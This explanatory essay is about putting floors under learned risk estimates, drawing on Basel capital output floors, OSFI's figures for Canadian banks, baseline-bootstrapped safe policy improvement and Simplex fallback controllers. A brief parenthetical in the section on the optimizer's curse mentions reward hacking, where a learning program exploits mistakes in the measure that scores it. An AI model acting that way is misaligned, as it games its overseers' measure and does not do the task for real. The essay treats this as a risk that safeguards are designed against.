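# Simple conservative baselines as floors under learned risk estimates

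## What does it mean to put a floor under a learned risk estimate?

A floor under a learned risk estimate is a rule that the risk figure people act on may not fall below a set share of a simple measure, whatever a more complex model produces. Bank regulators use such a rule to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must have. Similar rules exist in machine learning and aircraft control software, where a simple, trusted way of acting limits what a learned or complicated one may do. The complex model is often the better guide, but the floor is meant to protect against cases where it badly underestimates risk, by accident or because somebody gains from a low figure.

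Take a lender with a single book of loans. Its statistical model, fitted to years of repayment records, puts the risk of the book at 2. A regulator's table, in which the only input is the type of loan, gives 10. The units hardly matter; they could be the millions of its owners' money with which the lender must fund the book, so that the owners bear the first losses. With no floor the lender needs 2. With one, it needs

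R = max(r̂, φb).

Here the model fitted to data gives a *learned estimate* r̂ of 2, and the simple fixed rule gives a *benchmark* b of 10. The *floor factor* φ is the minimum share of the benchmark allowed for the final figure. The international bank rules set φ at 0.725, so φb is 7.25. The final figure, called the *floored estimate* R, is the larger of r̂ and φb, which is 7.25.

A floor is *binding* when φb exceeds r̂ and therefore determines the result, as it does here. If the model had produced 8, the lender would need 8 and the table would make no difference. If it had produced 12, the lender would need 12, even though the table gives less, because a floor never lowers an estimate. The model still determines how much the lender needs when its estimate is above 7.25, but it cannot bring that amount more than 27.5% below the table's figure. The *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from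 OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, describes capital floors as a "credible cap on the maximum benefit" that banks can draw from their own models.

The true risk, r, is not in the formula because nobody knows it at the time, but it is needed to judge the result. If r is 9, the model's figure of 2 leaves a *shortfall* of 7, the amount by which the figure used is below the true risk. The floor cuts that shortfall to 1.75. If r is 3, the model's figure is only 1 too low, and the floor puts the figure used 4.25 above the true risk. This excess is an *overcharge*, and it means the lender ties up owners' money that could have supported other loans.

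### Floors under risk are ceilings on value

Machine-learning researchers mostly use an inverted form of this idea, which takes a few terms to explain. A reward is a number that scores an action in a situation. Reinforcement learning methods train a program to make a sequence of decisions using the rewards that follow its actions. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of rewards from following it.

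Control engineers count costs where these researchers count rewards. A reward is just a cost with its sign reversed, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set out, so minimising expected cost and maximising value are one problem. The floor flips over in the same way. Write the estimated value as v̂ = −r̂, and

−max(r̂, φb) = min(−r̂, −φb) = min(v̂, −φb).

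For the lender, an estimated value of −2 runs into a ceiling of −7.25. Nothing has changed except the sign.

One well-known learning algorithm contains a ceiling of this kind. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) trains two neural networks to estimate the value of an action and uses the smaller estimate when updating them. This matches the minimum in the formula above, but neither estimate is a simple benchmark. Both are learned, partly from the same stored experience, so they can be wrong at the same time.

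Multiplying by φ works for risks because they are positive. Rewards can have either sign, and setting the ceiling on estimated reward at 72.5% of a benchmark value loosens it when the value is negative but tightens it when the value is positive, so a fixed margin is easier to handle than a share. The word "floor" can also mislead. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use it to mean a lower limit on how well the policy actually performs, whereas the ceiling limits how good an option is *estimated* to be. The ceiling is one way to achieve that floor, since an option that looks attractive only because of an estimation error loses its appeal once the estimate is capped.

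### Three designs

Simple baselines limit complex models in three main ways, and the lender's rule is only one of them.

A capital floor constrains only the bank's risk figure. The bank can still lend to whomever it likes, provided it has the capital. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must use the higher of its own total of risk-weighted assets (its assets, each multiplied by a risk weight) and 72.5% of the total under the standardised approach. In the standardised approach to credit risk, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes, the bank multiplies each exposure by a risk weight that the rule prescribes. The floor applies whenever φb exceeds r̂, even if nobody suspects the model or has evidence against it. *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor* (Acosta-Smith, Bassanin and Sabuga, 2026) describes the floor as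 a backstop against modelled figures that are too low for the riskiness of the underlying assets.

*Using the baseline's action where data are thin.* Here the bound applies to behaviour. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a fixed set of records and a known baseline policy, normally the one in use when the records were made. The method counts how often each action occurs in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability of taking that action. Everywhere else, it may follow the learned estimates.

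Suppose the lender has records of 50 applicants of a certain type. Its loan officers lent the full sum to 20 of them, lent half to 15, asked 10 for a guarantor and asked 5 for collateral, so the baseline probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The five loans with collateral happened to go very well. A learner with no constraint would ask every such applicant for collateral, based on only five cases. With a threshold of 12 cases, the new policy must keep asking for a guarantor 20% of the time and for collateral 10% of the time. It can reassign only the remaining 70%, and it gives all of that to either lending the full sum or lending half, whichever has the higher estimated value.

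In this design, the lender needs access to the old policy but does not need to know how well it performs, so nobody computes a benchmark figure. When the count falls below the designer's threshold, the new policy copies the old one, however good the estimate looks. The aim is for the new policy to do at least as well as the old one, less a small margin, with high probability.

One kind of floor works by handing over control to a trusted fallback while the system runs. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. They run the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. If a quick check then finds the list out of order, or if the fast program overruns a timer,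 the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the speed of the slow program sets a lower bound on performance.

Such a check is often impossible on a moving machine, because nobody can establish in time whether a steering command is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha describes, uses an easier test, which is whether the command would leave the system within its margin of stability. If it would not, the system rejects the command; otherwise it accepts the command without proof that it is right. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable.

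This design bounds the states that the system may enter. Engineers verify the simple controller beforehand, and a monitor checks the system during operation. There is no general formula for when to switch controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to systems with learned components, has engineers devise the switching rule separately for each system. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it can do less than the complex one. For example, a delivery robot's fallback can be to brake and stand still, even though this stops deliveries. A milder variant, shielding, rejects or alters single actions and may leave the complex controller in charge.

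Because the designs have different triggers, they can catch different mistakes. Suppose all of the lender's records come from calm years. Every count is high, so the count rule lets the learned policy depart from the baseline by any amount, while the regulator's table still gives 10. But a capital floor of 7.25 doesn't change an estimate of 8, even if that estimate is based on three loans.

### Honest error and gaming

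Suppose the lender's model used to give 6 for the book and now gives 2. The lender may have sold its riskiest loans, in which case the true risk fell too and the lower figure is fine. Or its analysts may have refitted the model to recent years in which few borrowers happened to default. The new figure is then wrong, but the error is honest because nobody chose the figure for being low. OSFI gives an example from the COVID pandemic, when government support to households and firms would have kept defaults artificially low, making records from those years a poor guide to the next downturn. The analysts may instead have tried a dozen defensible versions of the model and kept the one with the lowest output. This is *gaming*, which means lowering the estimate without lowering the risk.

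In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define a person's response to an automated decision rule as improvement if it causes a positive change in the true outcome, and as gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, whatever the motive. Borrowers can game a lender in this sense, for example by opening credit lines to obtain a favourable prediction (*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, 2025). The lender can do the same to its regulator, and more easily, because it builds the model as well as supplying the data. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) call this risk-weight "optimisation" and treat it as a separate concern from the statistical weaknesses of bank models. Banks might choose certain parameter values partly because those values yield lower capital requirements.

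Honest errors can fall on either side of the truth and may partly cancel over many loan books, whereas gaming pushes estimates in one direction. But selection can produce the same one-sided pattern without any gaming. Suppose five loan books each carry a true risk of 6, and a model errs independently on each and is as likely to err high as low. A lender that buys the book with the lowest estimate will buy one with an understated risk unless the model errs high on all five, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. Fujimoto and colleagues study the same effect in reinforcement learning, where a learner that always prefers the action with the highest estimated value turns errors that average zero into a consistent overestimate.

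The formula for R compares r̂ with φb in all these cases, regardless of why r̂ is low, so the regulator does not have to prove bad faith. But even if a lender really did sell its riskiest loans, R cannot fall below φb, and the sale lowers φb only if the table registers it. The rule works against gaming only as long as the lender cannot push b down along with r̂.

### Why a less accurate benchmark can still help

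It may seem odd to correct a good model with a worse one. Part of the answer is that the simple measure is not always worse. Aikman and colleagues split the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method is off on average over many samples of data, variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible model has low bias, but when data are scarce it fits random variation in its sample, and its variance can be large. A table that gives every loan of one type the same weight has high bias but no variance, because it estimates nothing from the sample. Aikman and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with 30 noisy readings from a smooth curve of London temperatures over a year. The true curve is a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-2 polynomial is too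 simple to match it, but still predicts it better than a degree-10 polynomial does.

A floor can help even when the benchmark is much worse than the model on average, because it uses the benchmark only where the model's estimate is far below it. Suppose there are 100 loan books. On 99 of them the true risk is 8 and the model gives exactly 8. On the last the true risk is 10 and the model gives 2. The benchmark table gives 10 for every book. The model's average error is 0.08, against 1.98 for the table. But a floor of 7.25 leaves the 99 good estimates unchanged and raises the bad one from 2 to 7.25, which cuts its shortfall from 8 to 2.75.

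The numbers in that example favor the floor. If the 99 ordinary books each had a true risk of 5 and the model estimated it exactly, the same floor would overcharge each book by 2.25, or about 223 in total, to remove 5.25 of shortfall from a single book. That could be worthwhile if shortfalls ruin lenders and overcharges only annoy them, but the difference in harm would have to be very large.

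## When does a floor limit the damage from a wrong or gamed estimate?

How much harm a bad estimate can do under a floor depends on the true risk r, the model's estimate r̂ and the floor φb. Write x⁺ for x where x is positive and for zero where it is not. Then

shortfall = (r − R)⁺ = (r − max(r̂, φb))⁺.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers from r gives the smaller of the two differences, so the expression in the outer brackets equals min(r − r̂, r − φb). Turning negative differences into zeros does not change their order, and therefore

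shortfall = min((r − r̂)⁺, (r − φb)⁺).

The same steps with the signs reversed give

overcharge = (R − r)⁺ = max((r̂ − r)⁺, (φb − r)⁺).

The floored estimate is the higher of the model's estimate and the floor, so its underestimate of the risk is the smaller of the two, but its overestimate is the larger.

The lender from before has a true risk of 9 and a floor of 7.25. If its analysts push the model's estimate down to 2, or even to zero, the shortfall is still 1.75. Working out this limit requires knowing how far the benchmark can lie below the true risk, but not how bad the model is. The benchmark's error is usually easier to judge, because the benchmark is a short table and the model has thousands of parameters. The floor also limits the reward for gaming. Lowering an honest estimate of 9 to 7.25 saves the lender 1.75, and lowering it further saves nothing more.

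The floor fully protects against every possible r̂ only if φb is at least r. With φ at 0.725, the benchmark must be at least 1.38 times the true risk. Even if the benchmark is perfectly accurate, a gamed model can leave up to 27.5% of the risk uncovered, because the discount that lets good models lower the charge is also available to bad ones.

Even when a model is accurate (r̂ = r), the floor overcharges the model's owner by φb − r whenever φb exceeds r, as it did for the ordinary loan books with a true risk of 5.

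### Choosing the option with the best estimate

So far the loan book has been fixed, but lenders choose which books to buy, partly by looking at the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how, even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too favourable on average. This bias hurt the lender that bought the book with the lowest of five estimates.

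Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof, which carries over from values to risks. Let i be the option with the lowest estimated risk and j the option with the lowest true risk. Then

rᵢ − r̂ᵢ ≥ rⱼ − r̂ᵢ ≥ rⱼ − r̂ⱼ.

The left-hand inequality holds because no true risk is below rⱼ, and the right-hand one holds because no estimate is below r̂ᵢ. Errors in the estimates don't affect which option is j, so rⱼ − r̂ⱼ averages zero if the estimates are right on average. The chosen option's risk is then, on average, at least as high as its estimate.

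With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the estimate for the option that looks best is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average bias is 1.54 standard deviations. The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, put the bias at 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22, which understated how much of the bias remains.

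This kind of selection can happen even if no lender compares loan books. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta, 2018) describes 100 hypothetical banks that apply the same unbiased model to different samples of loans, all with a true default probability of 0.1%. If each bank has 10,000 independent loans, the middle 95% of their estimates will range from about 0.04% to 0.17% by chance alone. A borrower who takes the cheapest offer will tend to borrow from a bank near the bottom of that range.

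Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior estimate made before seeing the analysis, giving the prior more weight where the analysis is noisier. This removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities used in the calculation are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. A floor needs only a table and a number φ, and it raises the risk estimates that chance has lowered most.

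But a floor also changes which option looks best. Suppose it is binding on every option. Then R equals φb, and a lender that wants the lowest R will choose the lowest b. The inequalities above still hold with φb in place of r̂, so the gap between true risk and floor is at least as large for the chosen option as for the truly safest one. In other words, the lender now selects for the table's errors where it used to select for the model's. And the table's errors are not a matter of luck. If the table understates one type of loan, it will do so again next year, and anyone who knows the loans can find that row. (Machine-learning researchers know a similar problem as reward hacking, when a program learns to exploit mistakes in the measure that scores it.)

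### Three loan books

This illustration uses invented numbers. Three loan books have different combinations of true risk and benchmark, and φ is 0.725. The table puts A at its true risk, B at twice its true risk and C at half its true risk.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk r | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Benchmark b | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Floor φb | 7.25 | 14.5 | 7.25 |
| Shortfall if gaming makes every r̂ = 2, no floor | 8 | 8 | 18 |
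| Shortfall if gaming makes every r̂ = 2, with the floor | 2.75 | 0 | 12.75 |
| Overcharge if every r̂ is honest, with the floor | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The floor reduces every shortfall, but it helps least with C, which needs it most. Suppose riskier loans pay more, so that A and B each earn 1 a year and C earns 2. With honest estimates and no floor, each book earns 10% on the owners' money. With gamed estimates and the floor, A earns about 14%, B about 7% and C about 28%. C is also the most attractive book with gamed estimates and no floor, when it earns 100% and the others earn 50%, but adding the floor raises the ratio of C's return to B's from two to four.

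With gamed estimates, a lender that has A and B has a shortfall of 16 without the floor and 2.75 with it. If it then swaps B for C, the shortfall rises to 15.5, while the money it needs falls from 21.75 to 14.5. The limit from the first identity still holds for each book, but it is loose for the new one.

The swap is much less appealing when the estimates aren't gamed, because the model then gives 20 for C, far above its floor. Only B is overcharged, so the lender has some reason to avoid B but no special reason to buy C. The dangerous loans are those whose risk both the model and the table understate.

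### One floor for the total, or one for each item

A regulator can apply the floor to each loan book or only to the sum, as the Basel rule does with a bank's total risk-weighted assets. A floor on the total is never the stricter of the two. For every item, max(r̂ᵢ, φbᵢ) is at least r̂ᵢ, so the sum of the floored items is at least the sum of the estimates. Each term is also at least φbᵢ, so the same sum is at least φ times the total benchmark. Hence

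Σ max(r̂ᵢ, φbᵢ) ≥ max(Σ r̂ᵢ, φ Σ bᵢ).

The two sides are equal only if r̂ᵢ is at least φbᵢ for every item or at most φbᵢ for every item.

Suppose the lender is honest about A and B but games C, so that its estimates are 10, 10 and 2, for a total of 22. The benchmarks add up to 40, so a floor on the total raises the estimate to 29. Floors on each item raise it to 10 + 14.5 + 7.25 = 31.75. The true total is 40, so the shortfall is 11 with a floor on the total and 8.25 with floors on each item. The difference of 2.75 is the amount by which the honest estimate for A exceeds A's own floor. A floor on the total lets that excess offset the low estimate for C.

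The looser version, the total floor, is more accurate when all three estimates are honest. It gives 40, which is exactly right, while item floors give 44.5. The table is wrong by a factor of two about both B and C, but those errors cancel in the sum, which is all the total floor uses. If gaming brings every estimate down to 2, both versions give 29, so the worst case for the total is the same.

The total floor doesn't control where the understatement goes. A lender whose honest estimates total 40 can understate them by 11 before the floor binds, and can do all of it on the loans that are easiest to game. Once the floor binds, the model's estimates no longer affect the requirement at the margin. Another book like A would then add 7.25 to the requirement, even though the model's honest estimate of its risk is 10.

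### The case for simple rules

A floor's protection depends on its benchmark, so it matters whether a crude table is ever likely to be right where an elaborate model is wrong. Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials, make the best-known argument that it is in their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*. They distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of outcomes, from uncertainty, where they don't. They argue that a rule should use all the available information under risk, but that a coarse rule can do better under uncertainty because its variance is lower. They estimate that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, yet a typical credit model uses only 20 to 30 years of data, and a market model may use less than five.

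Haldane and Madouros tested the idea on an artificial asset whose price followed a known process. With less than about two years of data, a simple model of its volatility predicted better than a model with exactly the right form. The model with the right form needed more than 400 years of data to overtake the simple one. The 400-year figure does not look robust, because Hinterschweiger and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found the model with the right form ahead with 40 years of data, though still behind with ten. In both simulations, five years of data would be too little for it to overtake the simple model.

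In the speech, Haldane and Madouros also compared about 100 large banks just before the 2008 crisis, 37 of which later failed or needed rescue. Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets did not differ significantly between the failures and the survivors. The leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of all assets without risk weights, was 1.2 percentage points lower among the failures.

Aikman and colleagues come closer to testing a floor. They took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011, split the record into ten-year blocks and drew blocks at random to build long artificial histories. They then compared three rules for the capital behind a typical large British bank's corporate loans: a flat 8%, a table based on credit ratings, and the Basel formula for internal models, with default probabilities estimated from the previous five years. The formula is meant to let losses exceed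 capital only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital ten times as often as that under the formula, and never under either simple rule. After several calm years, the last wave of defaults dropped out of the five-year window, so the formula required less capital just when a new wave could leave the bank short.

The simple rules succeeded partly because they required more capital; the model-based rule required only about two-thirds as much. But the rating table still did better when rescaled to require the same average amount.

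The result reversed for the worst-rated loans, where losses exceeded capital in 6% of periods under the model-based rule, 19% under the rating table and 30% under the flat charge. As with book C, the simple rules give a figure that is far too low for these loans.

Aikman and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which no estimated default probability could fall below half the historical average for its rating. Here, φ is 0.5 and b is the long-run default rate, with a separate floor for each rating. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital except on loans in the worst rating class, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the rating table. For the worst class, the floor cut the number and size of the failures by about a third. This is good evidence that floors help against unintentional error, although the test probably favoured the floor, because the artificial histories were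 reshuffled from the same record that would supply a historical average. The test did not cover gaming, as Aikman and colleagues point out.

Haldane and Madouros themselves recommended floors on model outputs, but only as a partial measure. A floor doesn't simplify the rulebook because it leaves the models in place, and they thought only removing the models would simplify it. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, accepts the compromise more readily and considers the final Basel III accord a step towards simplicity.

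### Crude rules are gamed too

The main objection to simple rules is that banks respond to them. Under a leverage ratio, a safe asset needs as much capital as a risky one, so a bank can raise its return by swapping safe assets for risky ones. The ratio then predicts failure less well. Haldane and Madouros accept this, and their data may contain an example. Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. These banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets. Haldane and Madouros offer another explanation, that small banks have simpler businesses and are easier to model.

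Hinterschweiger and colleagues put more weight on how banks respond. They point out that the studies in which the leverage ratio does best use international banks, and most countries had no leverage rule at the time. If they are right, a benchmark can have an excellent record because nobody yet had a reason to exploit it. This is a problem for anyone choosing a floor, because making the benchmark a floor gives people that reason.

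They separate two responses. In regulatory arbitrage, the bank rearranges or relabels its assets to reduce the requirement without changing the risk, which is gaming as defined earlier. In risk shifting, the rule changes which risks the bank wants to take. Taxes have the same two effects. Britain's sales tax has different rates for different foods, so the maker of Pringles argued in court that they were not crisps, winning in 2008 but later losing. A flat tax leaves less to argue about, but it can change how much people choose to work. Simplifying a rule leaves fewer openings for arbitrage but creates more risk shifting.

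Hinterschweiger and colleagues cite evidence of the second effect from Becker and Ivashina, who studied insurers. Insurers' capital rules treat all bonds within a rating band alike. The corporate bonds they held tended to be the riskier, higher-yielding ones in each band, and this tendency was stronger where capital rules constrained insurers more. Pension and mutual funds, which have no such rules, did not show this tendency.

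Their own study covers British mortgages from 2005 to 2013, when some banks moved from one flat risk weight to internal models that required less capital for safer loans. In areas where those banks did more of the lending, a larger share of mortgages were for less than about 85% of the property's value. This fits the idea that the flat weight had encouraged riskier lending, though the financial crisis occurred during this period and the researchers admit that their controls may not capture all of its effects. Where a floor binds, it restores some of that incentive, because all loans in the same row of the table again require the same capital per pound lent.

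Hinterschweiger and colleagues conclude that no single measure is both accurate and safe from exploitation, and that regulators should use several. Taking the larger of r̂ and φb applies this advice with two measures. A lender that buys C to exploit the table gains nothing if its model, which it has not gamed, gives 20, and a lender that games its model on B is still bound by the floor set from the table. This is a better argument for a floor than any claim that simple rules beat complex ones, because it does not require either measure to be reliable alone.

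### What the benchmark needs

The combination works only if the benchmark errs on the safe side where the model is weak. Accuracy on average is not enough, since the table in the three-book example has the right total and C is still 12.75 short. Where the model is good, a benchmark that is too high only produces overcharges like B's. A more detailed table can help, but it also tends to bring b closer to r̂. Pop and Pop (2025), in *Output floors in setting bank capital requirements*, tried a finer-grained benchmark on a fictional portfolio of small-business loans, with a bank that arranges its rating grades to minimise capital. The finer benchmark reduced the floor's effect on the requirement. That is an improvement if the lost part was an overcharge like B's, but not if it was protection against the gamed grades.

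The benchmark's errors also need to differ from the model's. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, found that a small set of different capital and liquidity measures was better than any single one at identifying which banks would fail in the 2008 crisis. Suppose a model badly understates the risk of 5% of loan books and a benchmark table badly understates the risk of 10%. If the errors are independent, both badly understate the risk of only 0.5% of books. If the regulator based the table on the same calm years that caused the model's errors, the overlap could be the full 5%, and the floor would give those books almost no protection.

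Even independent errors are less reassuring when a lender can choose among many books. Among 200 books on offer, there is a 63% chance that at least one belongs to that 0.5%, and a lender looking for the lowest R has a strong incentive to find it.

Finally, the benchmark's inputs must be hard to manipulate. If the table gives 20 for unsecured loans and 10 for secured ones, the lender might add some nearly worthless collateral to B to qualify it for the lower benchmark. The floor on B then drops from 14.5 to 7.25, and a gamed estimate of 2 leaves a shortfall of 2.75 where there was none before. Using the average benchmark of 13.33 for all three books would prevent this relabeling and put a floor of 9.67 under each of them, but C would still be 10.33 short and would remain the most attractive book to buy.

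## How does the output floor in bank capital rules work?

For most of its assets, a large bank has both a model and a table, like the lender in the earlier examples, and uses them to set risk weights. Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, plus further buffers. A $100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 30% counts as $30,000 and needs at least $2,400 of capital. With a risk weight of 15%, the minimum would be $1,200.

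### From default probability to risk weight

A bank may use its own models only after its supervisor approves them. For each group of similar loans, the models estimate two main quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank then loses, after selling any collateral. The bank puts both estimates into a formula that the Basel Committee wrote. For mortgages, the formula is

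K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √ρ × G(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)] − LGD × PD.

K is the capital needed per dollar lent, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The correlation ρ measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and the Committee fixes it at 0.15 for mortgages.

The formula assumes that each borrower's finances depend partly on the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and partly on their own luck, so defaults cluster in bad years. The term N[…] converts PD, the average default rate, into the default rate in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss in that year. The last term subtracts the average loss, which the bank should already cover through provisions and the interest it charges.

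With a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 20%, the default rate in the very bad year is 6.7%. The bank then loses 1.35% of what it lent. Subtracting the average loss of 0.1% leaves K at 1.25%. Multiplying K by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, gives a risk weight of 15.6%.

| PD | LGD | Default rate in the very bad year | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 11.0% | 25.1% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
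| 0.5% | 10% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so a bank that halves its LGD estimate halves its capital requirement for the loan. Halving PD from 1% to 0.5% cuts the requirement by 38%. Loans to companies use a similar formula, in which the correlation varies with PD and longer loans need more capital.

The last row of the table uses the lowest input values that the Basel rules allow for a mortgage. These input floors are weak: with both inputs at their minimums, a bank would need only $55 of capital for a $100,000 mortgage. The *output* floor gets its name because it applies to the final total.

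Everything the bank learns from data enters the Committee's formula through PD, LGD and, for some loans, an estimate of how much the borrower will owe at default. Banks have mostly estimated these with fairly ordinary regressions. In July 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The guide permits these techniques if the bank can adequately explain how the model works and if better performance justifies the added complexity. A neural network could supply the PD, but the formula would still turn that PD into a risk weight. The formula gives a PD of 0.1% the same weight whether the estimate reflects careful borrowers or a quirk of the training data.

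### The standardised table

The standardised approach needs no estimate of PD or LGD. For a mortgage on the borrower's own home, the Basel risk weight depends mainly on the loan's size relative to the property's value. It is 20% for a loan of up to half that value, 30% for a loan between 60% and 80% of it, and 70% for a loan that exceeds it. For companies, the weight usually depends on an outside agency's credit rating. It is 20% for a company rated AA and 100% for one rated BB. A large company with no rating also gets 100%, however safe it is.

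Suppose the $100,000 mortgage is on a home worth $140,000. The table gives it a weight of 30%, regardless of the borrower's savings or job history. The bank needs about $1,250 of capital with the model's weight of 15.6%, and $2,400 with the table's. If this loan were the bank's only asset, the output floor would raise the weight to 0.725 × 30% = 21.75% and the capital to $1,740.

### Why the floor compares totals

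The loan is not the whole bank, though. The rule compares only the bank's two totals and makes no adjustment to individual loans.

In a 2014 consultation, the Basel Committee considered separate floors for different types of risk as well as a single floor on the total. Separate floors would be stricter, as the three loan books showed, but a floor under each loan would also override the model for borrowers who are safe. A floor on the total lets the model distinguish between loans until the bank's overall discount reaches 27.5%.

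The total also includes risks that the bank does not model. Since the 2017 reforms, for example, the Basel rules have set the charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems) by a standard formula for every bank. The same charge enters both totals, which loosens the floor on the risks the bank does model. Suppose a bank's loans come to 60 under its models and 100 under the table. A floor on the loans alone would add 12.5. If operational risk adds 30 to both totals, the modelled total is 90 and the floor is 0.725 × 130 = 94.25, so the bank adds only 4.25. Each dollar of unmodelled risk lets the modelled figure for loans fall another 27.5 cents before the floor applies.

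### Royal Bank of Canada and TD

OSFI works out the floor for Canada's six largest banks, using their figures for the second quarter of 2024. Its formula for the risk-weighted assets that the floor adds is

add-on = 0.725 × (B − 12.5D) − (A − 12.5C).

A is the bank's total before the floor, and B is the total with the standardised approach throughout. D is the money the bank has set aside for possible losses on loans that have not gone bad. C is the net effect of such allowances on the bank's capital under its models. This money counts differently under the two approaches, so the formula subtracts it from both sides to make the totals comparable. Multiplying by 12.5 converts it from capital into risk-weighted assets, as in the mortgage calculation.

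For Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), in billions of Canadian dollars, A is 654, B is 965, C is 1 and D is 4. Hence

0.725 × (965 − 50) − (654 − 12.5) = 663.4 − 641.5 ≈ 21.9.

OSFI's figure is 21 billion because its inputs are not rounded. RBC had 83 billion of common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, which was 12.7% of risk-weighted assets before the floor. Adding 21 billion to risk-weighted assets lowers that ratio by about 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), to 12.3%.

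TD's inputs are 603, 865, 1 and 6, and the same formula gives 572.75 − 590.5 = −17.75. The add-on cannot be negative, so it is zero and TD's floor does not bind. The floor would bind without the allowances, because TD's modelled total is 69.7% of its standardised total, below the required 72.5%. Subtracting the allowances raises the proportion to 74.7%.

With the floor at the full 72.5%, the two banks would therefore have different incentives to make the same loan. Under the Basel weights, the example mortgage would add about 15.6% of its value to TD's risk-weighted assets. At RBC, where the floor binds, it would add 21.75%, and a better estimate of the borrower's PD would not change that figure.

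OSFI puts the total add-on for the six banks at about 85 billion. Scotiabank would lose the most, 86 basis points. But the same reforms removed an older rule that multiplied modelled risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.06, which reduced the six banks' total by roughly 90 billion. OSFI therefore calls the package broadly neutral for capital, though the effect differed by bank. TD gained 54 basis points from the removal and lost nothing to the floor, while Scotiabank had a net loss of 54.

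These results are sensitive to φ. Canada's floor is at 67.5% instead of the full 72.5%, and that difference of five percentage points removes nearly the whole 85 billion. The lower φ would reduce RBC's floor by about 46 billion and leave the bank well above it. On the 2024 figures, Scotiabank would be almost exactly at the point where the floor starts to bind, and the other five banks would be above it.

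### What OSFI wants the floor to do

OSFI gives three purposes for the floor. The first is to protect against faulty or aggressive modelling and reduce unexplained differences between banks' risk weights. The second is to make capital requirements swing less over the business cycle, since models fitted to a bank's own losses give lower figures after good years. The third is to help smaller banks compete, since they mostly use the standardised approach and may need much more capital than a large bank for the same loan.

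A floor at 72.5% only partly serves these aims. It still allows a bank with models to have a total 27.5% lower than a bank without them. In OSFI's stylised example of the business cycle, the modelled risk weight of mortgages moves between 14% and just over 20%, while the standardised weight stays at 20%. The floor on these mortgages alone would be 14.5%, so it would have an effect only when the modelled weight was near its lowest.

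### Earlier floors

Capital floors date from when banks were first allowed to use internal models for credit risk. The first Basel accord, of 1988, used only a short table of risk weights, such as 50% for a home mortgage and 100% for a loan to a company. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own risk estimates. Because nobody knew how far capital requirements would fall, the Basel Committee limited the drop to 5% below the Basel I level in the first year, then 10%, then 20%. It meant the limit to be temporary but extended it in 2009, after the financial crisis. Countries applied it unevenly, and the EU's version lapsed at the end of 2017.

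Canada kept a floor throughout. According to OSFI, it was 90% of the Basel I total from 2008 to 2018 and between 70% and 75% of the Basel II total from 2018 to 2023. The percentages are a poor guide to how strict these floors were, because the benchmark changed as well. The example mortgage had a weight of 50% in the Basel I table, so its contribution to the floor was 45% of the loan. The Basel II table gave it 35%, which made the contribution about 25%. It is now 21.75% at the full φ. (Standardised charges for operational risk, which the older benchmarks left out, push the other way.)

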